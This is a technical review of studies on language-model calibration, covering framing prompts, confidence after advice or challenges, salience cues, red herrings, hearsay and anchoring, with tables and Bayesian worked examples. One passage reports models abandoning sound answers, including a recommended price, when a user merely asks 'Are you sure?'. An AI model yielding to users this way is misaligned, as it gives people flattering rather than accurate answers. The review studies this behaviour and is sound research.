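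The direct prompt told the model it was an expert forecaster, asked it to weigh the evidence and the base rates, and warned against both overconfidence and underconfidence. The other prompt asked for a film script of under 150 words, set just after the event's deadline. In the script, the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened and mention the probability their models had given.

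Lu found that the direct forecasts were typically overconfident, especially when the models gave high probabilities. With the script, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its updated version (often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet) became extremely underconfident, giving probabilities of about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time.

This is probably a reversal, but the evidence is weaker than the number of questions suggests. Lu read the result from calibration plots, without a signed gap or an interval for either model, and described the direct forecasts only for the models in general. Only these two of the twelve models stood out as underconfident, and both date from 2024.

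The 50% forecasts could reflect a lean towards "no" instead of underconfidence. Only the results for low forecasts can distinguish the two. Events that an underconfident forecaster puts at 30% might happen only 10% of the time, while events given the same forecast by someone who leans towards "no" might happen 60% of the time.

Forecasts were also less accurate with the script. On the main set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Brier score rose from 0.195 with the direct prompt to 0.242 with the script, and Claude 3.6 Sonnet's rose from 0.181 to 0.235. On the 130 extra questions, their scores rose from 0.189 to 0.221 and from 0.180 to 0.269, respectively. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25, so hedging alone could explain most of the increase. The scores don't show whether the models also became worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Eleven of the twelve models scored worse with the script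 on the main set, including some that it didn't make obviously underconfident.

The two prompts differed in much more than the fictional setting. The direct prompt encouraged long reasoning, while the script prompt allowed little. A fairer test of the fictional setting would let the model reason at the same length before writing the scene.

The direction of the change is also hard to explain on the framing view. The script prompt described the forecasters as extremely accurate and never wrong, which should have pushed the probabilities towards 0% or 100%. The two Claude models moved towards the middle instead. The request clearly affected their answers, but not in the way its most prominent statement would suggest.

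### Why a high correlation can hide a reversal

Correlating the scores from two requests, as Kale did, can't rule out a reversal, because correlation ignores their level. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$ under the two requests, and suppose that

$$q_i = a + b\,p_i,\qquad b>0.$$

The correlation is then exactly 1, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. But with the same answers, the signed gap changes by

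$$\bar q-\bar p = a-(1-b)\,\bar p,$$

where the bars denote averages. If the second request halves every score and adds 25 points, for example, an average confidence of 90% falls to 70%, and a gap of +10 becomes −10.

Conversely, if a new request raises half the scores and lowers the other half by the same amounts, the correlation may be poor even though the gap does not change.

Xia and colleagues used correlation to compare scores from their seven versions of the confidence request. Scores correlated more strongly when only the scale or a key word changed than when phrases such as "Almost certain" replaced numbers, and larger models were more consistent. Correlation does not show whether average confidence was the same under each version.

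Their measure of spread is more useful because it gives an upper limit on how far average confidence can move. On SciQ, their easiest question set, a model's confidence in an answer typically had a standard deviation of 7 points across the seven confidence requests. Seven numbers with that standard deviation can differ by at most about 25 points, so the same limit applies to the difference in average confidence between any two requests. Across the ten versions of the instruction to answer, the standard deviation was 1 point, so the largest possible difference is between 4 and 5 points.

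The average ECE of verbalized confidence on SciQ was 0.15, so the signed gap averaged at most about 15 points. Rewording the request for confidence could have reversed a gap that large, but rewording the instruction to answer could not have. These limits are extremes, and the actual differences were probably much smaller.

### Which requests reverse the sign

| Change to the request | Quantity | Effect on the direction |
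|---|---|---|
| Full prompt instead of a bare question | Token confidence | Reversed in 18 of 20 combinations |
| Film script instead of a direct forecast | Event forecasts | Probably reversed in two of twelve models |
| Percentage instead of a decimal | Verbalized confidence | None in five small models, though one gap shrank by 28 points |
| Warnings of missing information | Verbalized confidence | None in five models, and the gaps hardly changed |
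| Scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 | Verbalized confidence | Unknown, since ECE has no sign |
| Several weighted estimates | Estimates in probability problems | Unknown, since the errors are absolute |

The framing view is right about token confidence, and probably about some forecasts. No experiment here shows a change of wording switching a model between overconfidence and underconfidence when it states its confidence in its own answers. But most of these tests used models whose confidence was 10 to 80 points away from their accuracy, which is too large a gap for a modest change in confidence to reverse. GPT-5 was within four points of perfect calibration on the clinical questions, but its test changed the request only by adding the warnings, which lowered its confidence by about one point. For a model that close to calibration, a spread like the one Xia and colleagues found when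 they reworded the request for confidence could be enough to reverse the direction of the error.

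## Confidence in a model's own answer and in a challenged one

In a conversation, a model's answer usually remains in its context when the user challenges it or asks how confident the model is. The earlier answer and the challenge can each change the model's confidence, even though the question and the correct answer stay the same.

### An answer, then advice

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues measured the two effects separately. A model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers measured its confidence using the two options' token probabilities, rescaled to match accuracy as closely as possible.

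A second prompt repeated the question and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also gave advice from another language model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blanked out. The model then chose again, and the researchers measured its confidence in its first choice, even if it had switched.

A language model has only the text in its context, so hiding its first answer removes that answer completely. Reading the token probabilities also adds nothing to the text. This design wouldn't work with people, because they would remember their first answer.

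Averaged over the kinds of advice, seeing its own answer raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence in that answer by 21 percentage points. The increase was about 20 points for Gemma 3 27B and 14 for GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't expose token probabilities for o1-preview, but the model's choices showed the same pattern. It changed 18% of its answers when it could see them and 43% when it couldn't.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues then compared each model's final confidence with the confidence Bayes' theorem would give, based on the model's initial confidence and the stated accuracy of the advice. The table shows the difference in percentage points, where positive numbers mean the model was overconfident.

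| Model | No advice, answer hidden | No advice, answer shown | Opposing advice, answer hidden | Opposing advice, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.1 | +21.0 | −30.0 | +8.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −7.9 | +14.4 | −33.8 | +0.7 |
| GPT-4o | −15.4 | +13.6 | −31.2 | −25.0 |

All three models were too confident when they could see their own answer and got no advice, and far too unsure when their answer was hidden and they got opposing advice. But in an ordinary chat the answer is visible, and with it visible, only GPT-4o went from overconfident to underconfident when it got opposing advice. In the Gemma models, the confidence gained from seeing the answer roughly cancelled the overreaction to the advice. Both errors were large in Gemma 3 27B, but they offset each other so closely that its confidence ended up almost exactly where Bayes' theorem would put it.

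These scores compare confidence with a calculated ideal instead of with accuracy, so they are not signed gaps. Without advice, the ideal is the model's first confidence, which makes the score close to a signed gap if that first confidence was well calibrated. GPT-4o's first confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14 even after rescaling, so its score of +13.6 might not be overconfidence when measured against accuracy. With opposing advice, accuracy would be an unfair standard, because the answering model had no way of knowing that the researchers had invented the advising model and made it disagree regardless of whether the first answer was right.

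### How far advice should move a model

Suppose a model is 80% confident in its first answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.8\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.7}\approx 63\%.$$

The model's confidence should fall by 17 points, and it should keep its answer. When its answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B overreacted by an average factor of 2.58. At that ratio, its confidence would fall to about 37%, and it would switch. The average ratio was 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. For supporting advice, the ratios were only 1.10, 1.26 and 1.08, in the same order as the table.

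With two options, a model that followed Bayes' theorem would switch only when its confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma 3 12B switched at much higher levels of confidence. The table gives the confidence below which it switched more than half the time, again with its answer hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Correct threshold | Gemma 3 12B's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
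| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The top row is the most striking. The prompt explained that 50% was random chance, so advice at that level is worthless, yet the model usually followed it when its own confidence was, say, 70%.

Newer models also change their answers when mildly challenged. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) reports that a single "Are you sure?" often made Claude replace its recommended price with one the user had suggested, even an implausible one. ChatGPT was more cautious about changing its recommendation. The finding covers only the models' choices, so it doesn't show how much confidence either model lost.

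### Why a visible answer carries weight

The probability that a model repeats an answer it has just read may partly reflect a habit of repetition, as Michael and colleagues found with written reasoning. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested this by asking a model which of two numbers was even, then replacing its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own answer only 8.8% of the time. So it wasn't simply copying, though it left an obvious mistake in place about a quarter of the time. Copying could matter more on hard questions about latitude, where the model has less knowledge to check the visible answer against.

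In another test, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model. Showing that answer then no longer affected choices, which changed in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The researchers conclude that models favour an answer because it is their own, a tendency psychologists call choice-supportive bias in people. However, the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to give its answer less weight.

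### The same answer in the user's message

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) also tested how attribution affects stated confidence. They gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU to six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model rated its confidence in an answer that appeared either as its own reply or inside the user's message.

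Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 points for the probability of "True", 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for phrases from "very low" to "very high". The effect on stated percentages ranged from 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35 in Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points on the same three measures. The average differences were also positive on mathematics problems, common misconceptions and questions without answer options.

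Putting the answer in the user's message brought the tuned models' calibration closer to that of their base versions. The table gives the average ECE for the six open models.

| Way of measuring confidence | Base model | Tuned model, own answer | Tuned model, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrases | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

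Changing the attribution closed about half the calibration gap between base and tuned models when confidence was measured by the probability of "True", and five-sixths of it when confidence was measured by stated percentages. When confidence was measured by phrases, the tuned models became better calibrated than the base models.

But the test favours anything that lowers confidence, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the models rate all four options for each question, so exactly 25% of the rated answers were right. From the totals they report for the four options, I calculated that average stated confidence was about 79% for the model's "own" answers and 61% for the user's. The models were therefore overconfident by about 54 points on their "own" answers and 36 on the user's. On average they remained overconfident in both cases, though an 18-point drop could turn the smaller overconfidence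 found on easier questions into underconfidence.

Rating every option also means that most of the "own" answers were ones the model would never have chosen. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model trusts an answer because it treats having produced it as a sign that there was good reason for it. If so, it would be easy to raise a model's confidence in a planted answer by presenting it as the model's own. The wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer" when the answer's position changed, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

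### How much does the answer itself matter?

Seo, Lim and Kim (2026), in *ADVICE*, argue that a model's confidence rating hardly depends on the answer it rates. They gave Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B the same question with different answers and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each possible rating. For many pairs of answers, the two sets of probabilities were nearly identical. When they replaced the answer with meaningless filler, the models' ratings still leaned heavily towards high confidence.

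The filler test is more convincing because no sensible reading of the task justifies high confidence in an answer that isn't there. Similar ratings for two different answers, by contrast, can be reasonable if both are wrong, and with four options, half of the possible pairs consist of two wrong answers.

This answer-independence explains poor discrimination better than it explains overconfidence, though Seo and colleagues call it a primary cause of overconfidence. A model whose confidence didn't depend on its answers could state 50% every time. Its confidence wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it would be underconfident on any test where it got more than half right.

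They also trained the models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, which lowered Gemma's ECE on trivia from 0.219 to 0.062 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.77. The training rewarded the model for giving the right answer more confidence than the wrong one, with the two confidences adding up to 100%. That teaches calibration fairly directly, so the improvement doesn't prove that ignoring the answer was the original problem.

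In other experiments, the answer has some influence on stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a model's activations just after the answer predict its stated confidence much better than those just before it, and concludes that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

When Kim and Kang supplied the answers, models gave the correct one only 5.6 points more confidence than a wrong answer from another model. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. Zhao and colleagues, who describe Qwen2.5-3B as "confident in what it said, not in what is true", saw a similar preference inside the model. Replacing its wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer weakened the internal signal for high confidence.

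So a model slightly favours an answer it would have given, even when someone else supplies it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found much larger differences, which suggests that apparent authorship matters more than the content of the answer, though the two experiments used different models and questions.

### What happens to stated confidence

The change-of-mind experiment measured only token confidence, and stated confidence doesn't necessarily move with it. *Not One Belief* (2026) measured both after various follow-up messages. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions, the likelihood of the answer rose but stated confidence didn't in 172 cases, and stated confidence fell in 51 of those. Stated confidence dropped on all six datasets used to test Qwen2.5-7B, but the pattern didn't hold in any other model family. In Phi-4, stated confidence moved the other way after all four main messages.

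After Qwen2.5-7B was shown a message meant to persuade it, its stated confidence averaged about 30 points below its accuracy. Such severe underconfidence is rare in a small model, since nearly all the small models in earlier experiments were overconfident.

The timing of the request can also reverse the direction of miscalibration. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared the confidence that people and four chatbots reported before and after a task. In one of its studies, Claude Sonnet was underconfident beforehand and overconfident afterwards, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Haiku were overconfident both times. Sonnet's shift fits the idea that answering makes a model more confident, but in another study Sonnet was underconfident both times.

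These shifts may occur because stated confidence partly measures how likely a model is to stand by an answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then decide separately whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, ratings on a ten-step scale predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 AUROC. For token confidence, the difference was 0.02.

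That would be unsurprising if the models withheld every answer they gave a low rating. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision but predicted correctness barely better than chance. Four reasoning models also showed the stronger link between stated confidence and the decision. If stated confidence works this way, it makes sense that it falls when the answer seems to be the user's, because the model then has no answer of its own to stand by.

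### Two biases, or one tendency to go along?

These results might come from two opposite biases, one towards the model's own answer and one towards objections. They might also come from a single tendency to favour whatever the conversation currently supports, which is the model's answer until someone disputes it.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, offer some support for a single tendency. They suggest that a model with little knowledge of a claim is more easily swayed by seeing it in the prompt, and they found that this suggestibility was greater on claims where accuracy was lower. Gemma 3 12B's behaviour is consistent with this idea, since it nearly always changed its answer after opposing advice when its confidence was below a certain level and rarely did when its confidence was above it.

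But a model that went along with everything should also overreact to agreement, and the three models hardly did. Part of the reason is that confidence can't rise above 100%. In the earlier example, support from an adviser with 70% accuracy should raise confidence from 80% to about 90%, so the model could overreact by a factor of 1.9 at most, compared with almost 5 for opposing advice. But two of the three models averaged only about 1.1, well below the limit of 1.9, so the ceiling probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

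A single tendency also does not easily explain why the source of an answer matters. Another model's answer did not sway the model when it was merely visible, and the model had less confidence in an answer from the user than in the same answer from itself. A tendency to go along mainly with oneself and with whoever disagrees would amount to two biases. I think two biases better describe the evidence on token confidence, but there is too little evidence on stated confidence after a challenge to decide between one bias and two.

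The direction of the error can follow a stable rule. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues fitted a formula to Gemma 3 12B's answers on factual questions, using its initial confidence, the advice it received and whether its first answer was visible. The formula also closely predicted the model's confidence on school mathematics problems. This meets the loosest standard of stability, although both tests used the same two-step format. The rule would need different weights for GPT-4o, which lost far more confidence than Gemma when advice contradicted an answer it could see.

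## Whether prominent but irrelevant cues move confidence

A user's objection can be a good reason for a model to lower its confidence. The salience account of human error makes the stronger claim that drawing attention to a detail changes people's judgments even when the detail gives them no new information. To test this on a language model, researchers would have to change how prominent a detail is, keep the correct answer the same, and record both the model's stated probability and its accuracy. Most studies of cues instead record measures such as which answer a model chooses or how difficult it rates a problem.

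### Which source a model believes

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 scenarios in which two observers disagree, for example about where an object is. In one set of prompts, one observer had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked 13 models which observer had the better record and, in a separate prompt, which account to favour. They then swapped the records and measured how much the models' choices changed.

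Eight models identified the better record at least 98% of the time. The table gives their results on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in how often each model chose one of the two accounts.

| Model | Identified the better record | Change when records were swapped | Change when text order was swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | −8.2 |
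| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | +0.7 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | +4.0 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | +6.3 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | +33.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | +73.0 | +5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | +88.3 | +1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | +100.0 | −0.2 |

An observer's record is relevant evidence, so a large change is sensible. If exactly one of the two accounts is true, both are equally likely beforehand, and the observers err independently, an observer who is right half the time adds no information. The other observer's account then has a 7/8 chance of being true. Swapping the records should move an account's probability from 12.5% to 87.5%, and a model that picks the likelier account should change its answer every time, as GPT-6 Sol did. Qwen3.8-27B could identify the better record but never used this to choose an account.

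Text order is a better example of an irrelevant cue, because the prompt states separately when each event happened. It had almost no effect on the choices of GPT-6 Sol, Kimi-K2.6 or Claude Opus 4.7, but it strongly affected those of two Qwen models. The choices of InternVL3.5-14B, a weaker model, moved by 39 points in the opposite direction to those of Qwen3.5-27B.

Repetition also makes a claim more prominent without adding evidence, but it had a much smaller effect. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same report changed them by 5.7. When the second speaker's report came from a separate observation, which is new evidence, choices changed by 58.7 points.

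These results don't show how confident the models were. A model whose probability for an account fell from 95% to 60% would choose that account both times and show no effect, while a model whose probability fell from 51% to 49% would switch accounts and show the largest possible effect. Zhang and colleagues also didn't mark the choices right or wrong, because the evidence doesn't settle which account is correct.

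### Reminders and shopping cues

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether they could make three Qwen models use the records. They added a passage to the prompt that restated the facts about each source, including its record. The passage contained no new information, but with it the effect of swapping the records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts by source made little further difference. When the researchers also added a rule for weighing evidence, the effect reached about 65 points in both models.

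The restatement changes little except prominence, and it worked on these two models, but the 9-billion-parameter model did not use the records under any version of the prompt. The restatement covered all the relevant facts, including when events happened and whether two reports came from the same source, so it didn't favour one cue over another. The weighting rule is an instruction about how to reason, so its effect is weak evidence about salience.

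In one control, adding irrelevant text of the same length cut the effect of text order from 41.8 to 16.0 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 26.7 to 11.7 in Qwen3.6-27B. Without this control, a researcher who highlighted a fact and saw the order effect shrink might credit the fact, even though adding any passage would have caused much of the reduction.

Reminders don't always have an effect. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tested whether models could tell a source that had begun to lie from an honest source reporting a real change. The models tended to blame the source, so the researchers added a line saying that lying and real change were about equally common. When the source was honest, the three models' results changed by −0.09, 0.00 and +0.03, all short of the +0.10 the researchers had set in advance as evidence of an effect. The line may have worked against its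 purpose because it also mentioned lying.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested a related theory of attention that Shleifer helped develop for people. Twelve models chose between a standard and a premium version of a product after a sentence that described the purchase as either a treat or a routine need. All twelve chose the premium version more often when the purchase was described as a treat, on average more than twice as often.

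The theory says that people choose the better product in such cases because they pay more attention to quality and less to price. The researchers could check this in ten of the models by varying the prices and descriptions slightly. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both more attention to quality and less to price, and 12% showed the reverse of both. The cues therefore moved the models' choices in the same direction as people's, but apparently through a different mechanism from the one the theory proposes.

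Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive to the cues as the smaller Gemma 3 4B. The cues had the most effect when a model was nearly undecided without them. If stated confidence works the same way, a cue should shift a confidence of 60% more than one of 99%, and tests on questions where models are almost certain would miss the effect. But the experiment can't show whether any model was overconfident, because there is no correct choice between two jars of jam.

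### Red herrings

A red herring is a prominent but irrelevant detail in a problem that has a correct answer. *Wrong and More Confident* reports an experiment that tested red herrings on 38 models, using 60 graduate microeconomics problems. Each problem had a version with an extra passage, typically about 37 words long, that looked relevant but didn't affect the solution. Each model answered every version five times, both with and without a request for an explanation.

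The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points. Models that reason at length by default lost about as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode.

In a separate prompt, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. They were not asked for the probability that an answer was right, despite the words "more confident" in the paper's title. They rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier on average, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The safer conclusion is that the models' ratings didn't reflect the added difficulty.

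If stated confidence also stayed the same while accuracy fell by 12.3 points, the signed gap would rise by the same amount. A model that was underconfident by 5 points would become overconfident by about 7. The irrelevant passage would have caused this reversal by making the problem harder, so the difficulty view would predict it too. To separate the effect of salience from that of difficulty, researchers would need a cue that doesn't change accuracy, or a comparison with equally hard problems that contain no red herring.

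The title's claim also rests on which problems had the largest drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the quarter of problems that the models had rated easiest and by 6.1 points on the quarter rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because the models had never solved 42% of the hardest-rated problems, so their accuracy on those couldn't fall. Excluding the problems that a model rarely or never solved weakened the link between rated difficulty and the drop in accuracy, and the link was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

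With the red herring, models with no reasoning mode lost about 14 points of accuracy but gave the same answer slightly more consistently, so agreement between repeated answers would not have revealed the drop in accuracy. This isn't a fair test of confidence estimates based on sampling, because the researcher had set the models to vary their answers as little as possible. It does show that a distracted model can give the same wrong answer every time.

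Token probabilities may be more responsive. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added up to ten misleading passages to each question and found that the uncertainty in the models' token probabilities rose steadily. Confidence therefore moved in the right direction, but accuracy fell as the passages became more similar to the question. A fall in confidence shows better calibration only if it matches the fall in accuracy.

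*CaliDist* (2026) measures how much a model's answer and confidence change when the prompt includes irrelevant but plausible information, and scales the confidence accordingly. In four models, the answers that barely changed were often right more than 80% of the time, and accuracy dropped sharply as instability rose. This pattern helps to spot errors but complicates the test of salience, because the questions where a cue has the most effect are also the ones that are hard for the model.

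### Phrases in the model's own reasoning

The cues can also come from the model's own reasoning. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for phrases in that reasoning that go with high or low confidence. They gave seven open models multiple-choice questions, added "So, the answer is" after the reasoning, and measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen option. They then used regression to relate this confidence to the phrases the model had used.

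In R1 Qwen, one of the models, "options hmm" and "answer wait let" were associated with higher confidence, even though a person who wrote them would seem unsure. "Really stuck" was associated with lower confidence, as one would expect, but so were "km upstream" and "Pythagorean theorem", which probably only marked the question as mathematics and didn't themselves affect the model's confidence.

The researchers therefore ran one test in which they told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, and another in which they told it to use them. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), with accuracy in brackets.

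| Model | Usual prompt | Told to avoid the phrases | Told to use the phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 (62.7%) | 0.318 (63.0%) | 0.312 (61.6%) |
| Qwen3 | 0.198 (75.9%) | 0.166 (82.6%) | 0.167 (81.5%) |
| Nemotron | 0.415 (51.0%) | 0.334 (55.3%) | 0.409 (49.6%) |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 (79.5%) | 0.194 (73.4%) | 0.209 (71.4%) |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 (78.3%) | 0.191 (79.5%) | 0.197 (79.1%) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 (27.4%) | 0.205 (50.1%) | 0.245 (29.7%) |
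| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 (66.0%) | 0.128 (65.4%) | 0.132 (24.5%) |

Telling the models to avoid the phrases lowered the ECE in six of the seven, which Ozaki and colleagues take as evidence that the phrases cause overconfidence. Telling them to use the phrases raised the ECE in only two models and lowered it in the other five, although the paper says this made the models more overconfident, as expected. Since opposite instructions both lowered the ECE in most models, the phrases themselves may not be the reason it fell.

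Changes in accuracy explain some of the improvement. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 23 points when it avoided the phrases. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 60% before and 71% after. In that case, the instruction meant to reduce its confidence would have raised it, and its calibration would have improved only because it got more answers right.

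Phi-4 mini is an even stranger case. It was overconfident under the usual prompt, so its mean confidence was above its accuracy of 66%. When it had to use the phrases linked to high confidence, its mean confidence was at most 37.7% (24.5 + 13.2), a fall of at least 28 points. Its accuracy also dropped to about chance level. The instruction seems to have disrupted the model's reasoning altogether.

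The best evidence that the phrases matter comes from a test on new material. The researchers took phrases from three sets of reading and common-sense questions and told five models to avoid them when answering questions on mathematics and general knowledge. ECE fell in all five, by between 0.004 and 0.131. Accuracy also rose in all five, so even here it's unclear how much of the fall in ECE came from a change in confidence. All seven models in the main experiment remained overconfident, and the study shows no sign of a reversal.

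### "You learned" and "someone said"

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured stated probabilities directly. Each item described a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was. In an example from the study's introduction, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a nearby water festival makes rain less likely. The prompt introduced new facts like this one with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Half of the new facts made the statement more likely and half made it less likely.

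Across 15 combinations of model and settings, a stated fact moved the probability in the expected direction by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. Adding "someone said" reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, where the difference was too small to establish, and Qwen3.5-4B, where the movement was slightly larger.

Hearsay is a reason for caution, so this cue is relevant. If the speaker is right with probability $r$ and a false remark tells the model nothing, the model's probability should move $r$ times as far as it would for an established fact. GPT-6.1 Sol's probability moved 25.3 points for a stated fact and 19.9 for a reported one, which would be right for a speaker who is correct 79% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure is 86%. Neither figure seems unreasonable for an anonymous remark about an everyday scene. Jhang doesn't claim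 that models react too much or too little, because the items specify the correct direction of the change but not its correct size.

The share of movements that went the wrong way also rose under "someone said", from 9.2% to 11.7% in GPT-6.1 Sol and from 7.9% to 12.5% in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang concludes that hearsay changes the direction of some updates as well as their size. Noise would produce some of this increase, though, because GPT-6.1 Sol's answers to the same prompt differed by 2.3 points on average, and random variation reverses a small movement more easily than a large one.

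A more interesting result is that the models didn't apply one discount to all hearsay.

| Model | Supporting fact, stated | Supporting fact, reported | Opposing fact, stated | Opposing fact, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | +24.0 | −18.6 | −13.9 |

OLMo-2 discounted only the supporting facts, while the two newer models mainly discounted the opposing ones. The change in wording therefore lowered OLMo-2's average probability by about 5 points and raised GPT-6.1 Sol's by about 3. If people had recorded how often the statements were true, shifts of this size could have turned a small average overestimate into an underestimate for OLMo-2, and the reverse for GPT-6.1 Sol.

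### Random numbers, labels and the order of questions

In the study of multi-estimate formats, Jhang also tested cues that the prompt described as random. Jhang first asked models whether a factual quantity was higher or lower than a number attributed to a random number generator, then asked them to estimate the quantity. The number was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang measured the effect on a scale where 0 means the number had no effect on the estimate and 1 means the estimate moved as far as the number did.

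Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, while gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04. The effect was also small in GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the true value is 300, the random numbers are 450 and 200. A model with Qwen's score would answer about 440 when given 450 and about 205 when given 200, assuming its estimates are centred on the truth. Changing the irrelevant number would therefore turn an overestimate into an underestimate. But these are errors in the estimates, and the model gave no confidence level with them.

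Another of Jhang's tests did ask models for probabilities, in this case how likely one of two everyday options was to be better for a person. The prompt labelled one option as the current arrangement or filled it in as the default, and said that this option had been picked at random. None of the planned tests showed a reliable effect of either cue. By contrast, advice from someone who had reviewed the person's situation shifted the probability by more than 5 points in every configuration. The models seem to have distinguished relevant from irrelevant cues quite well, although there were no correct answers to compare their judgments with.

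In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI, and the prompt told them what share of the texts were. Models trained only to predict text adjusted too little for this base rate, while the tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 adjusted too much. Rewording the prompt changed how much the tuned models adjusted, but they still adjusted too much, and the untuned models still adjusted too little.

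*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* comes closest to showing that prominence affects a stated probability that has a known standard. The models estimated whether a man or a woman was the doctor after learning that one of them had performed surgery. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered questions about how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, it gave a probability of 100% in all 210 cases. When it answered those questions last, its median probability was 95%. The order of the questions also had a large effect on GPT-4o and a smaller one on people.

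The salience view predicts this direction, since questions about the evidence moved the answer towards the evidence. But Claude had also just written that no nurses perform surgery, which implies that the answer is 100%. The earlier questions may have helped by giving it a premise to reason from, not by drawing its attention to the evidence. This problem also leaves no room for a reversal, because the correct answer is 100% and a wrong answer, such as 95%, can only be too low.

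### The missing experiment

No study here shows a model switching between overconfidence and underconfidence because one detail became more prominent. None rules it out either, because each lacks a measure of confidence, lacks a correct answer, or changes something besides prominence.

A direct test would give current models the urn and taxicab problems, on which people make opposite errors. Each pair of prompts would contain the same base rate and evidence, but one prompt would emphasise the base rate and the other the witness. New stories and varied numbers would prevent the models from recalling the famous answer.

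The test would need a fair number of problems to show a reversal, because people's average error on the urn problem was only about 5 points. If a model's answers were split evenly between 25% and 80%, their standard deviation would be 27.5 points. The 95% interval would then be narrower than ±5 points only with more than

$$\left(\frac{1.96\times 27.5}{5}\right)^2 \approx 116$$

independent answers in each version. Asking the same problem 116 times would not do, because the result might hold only for that problem.

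A bigger difficulty is that models may make no errors for a cue to change. Jhang found that leading models made almost none on base-rate problems that stated the numbers plainly. One way around this is to put the numbers into a story. In small pilots with four such problems per condition, GPT-4o-mini was off by 11 points on average and Qwen3-8B by 30, though both are weak models by current standards. The other way is to stop the model from writing out its reasoning, as *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) did with ChatGPT on classic urn problems. A taxicab version of the same design would complete the comparison.

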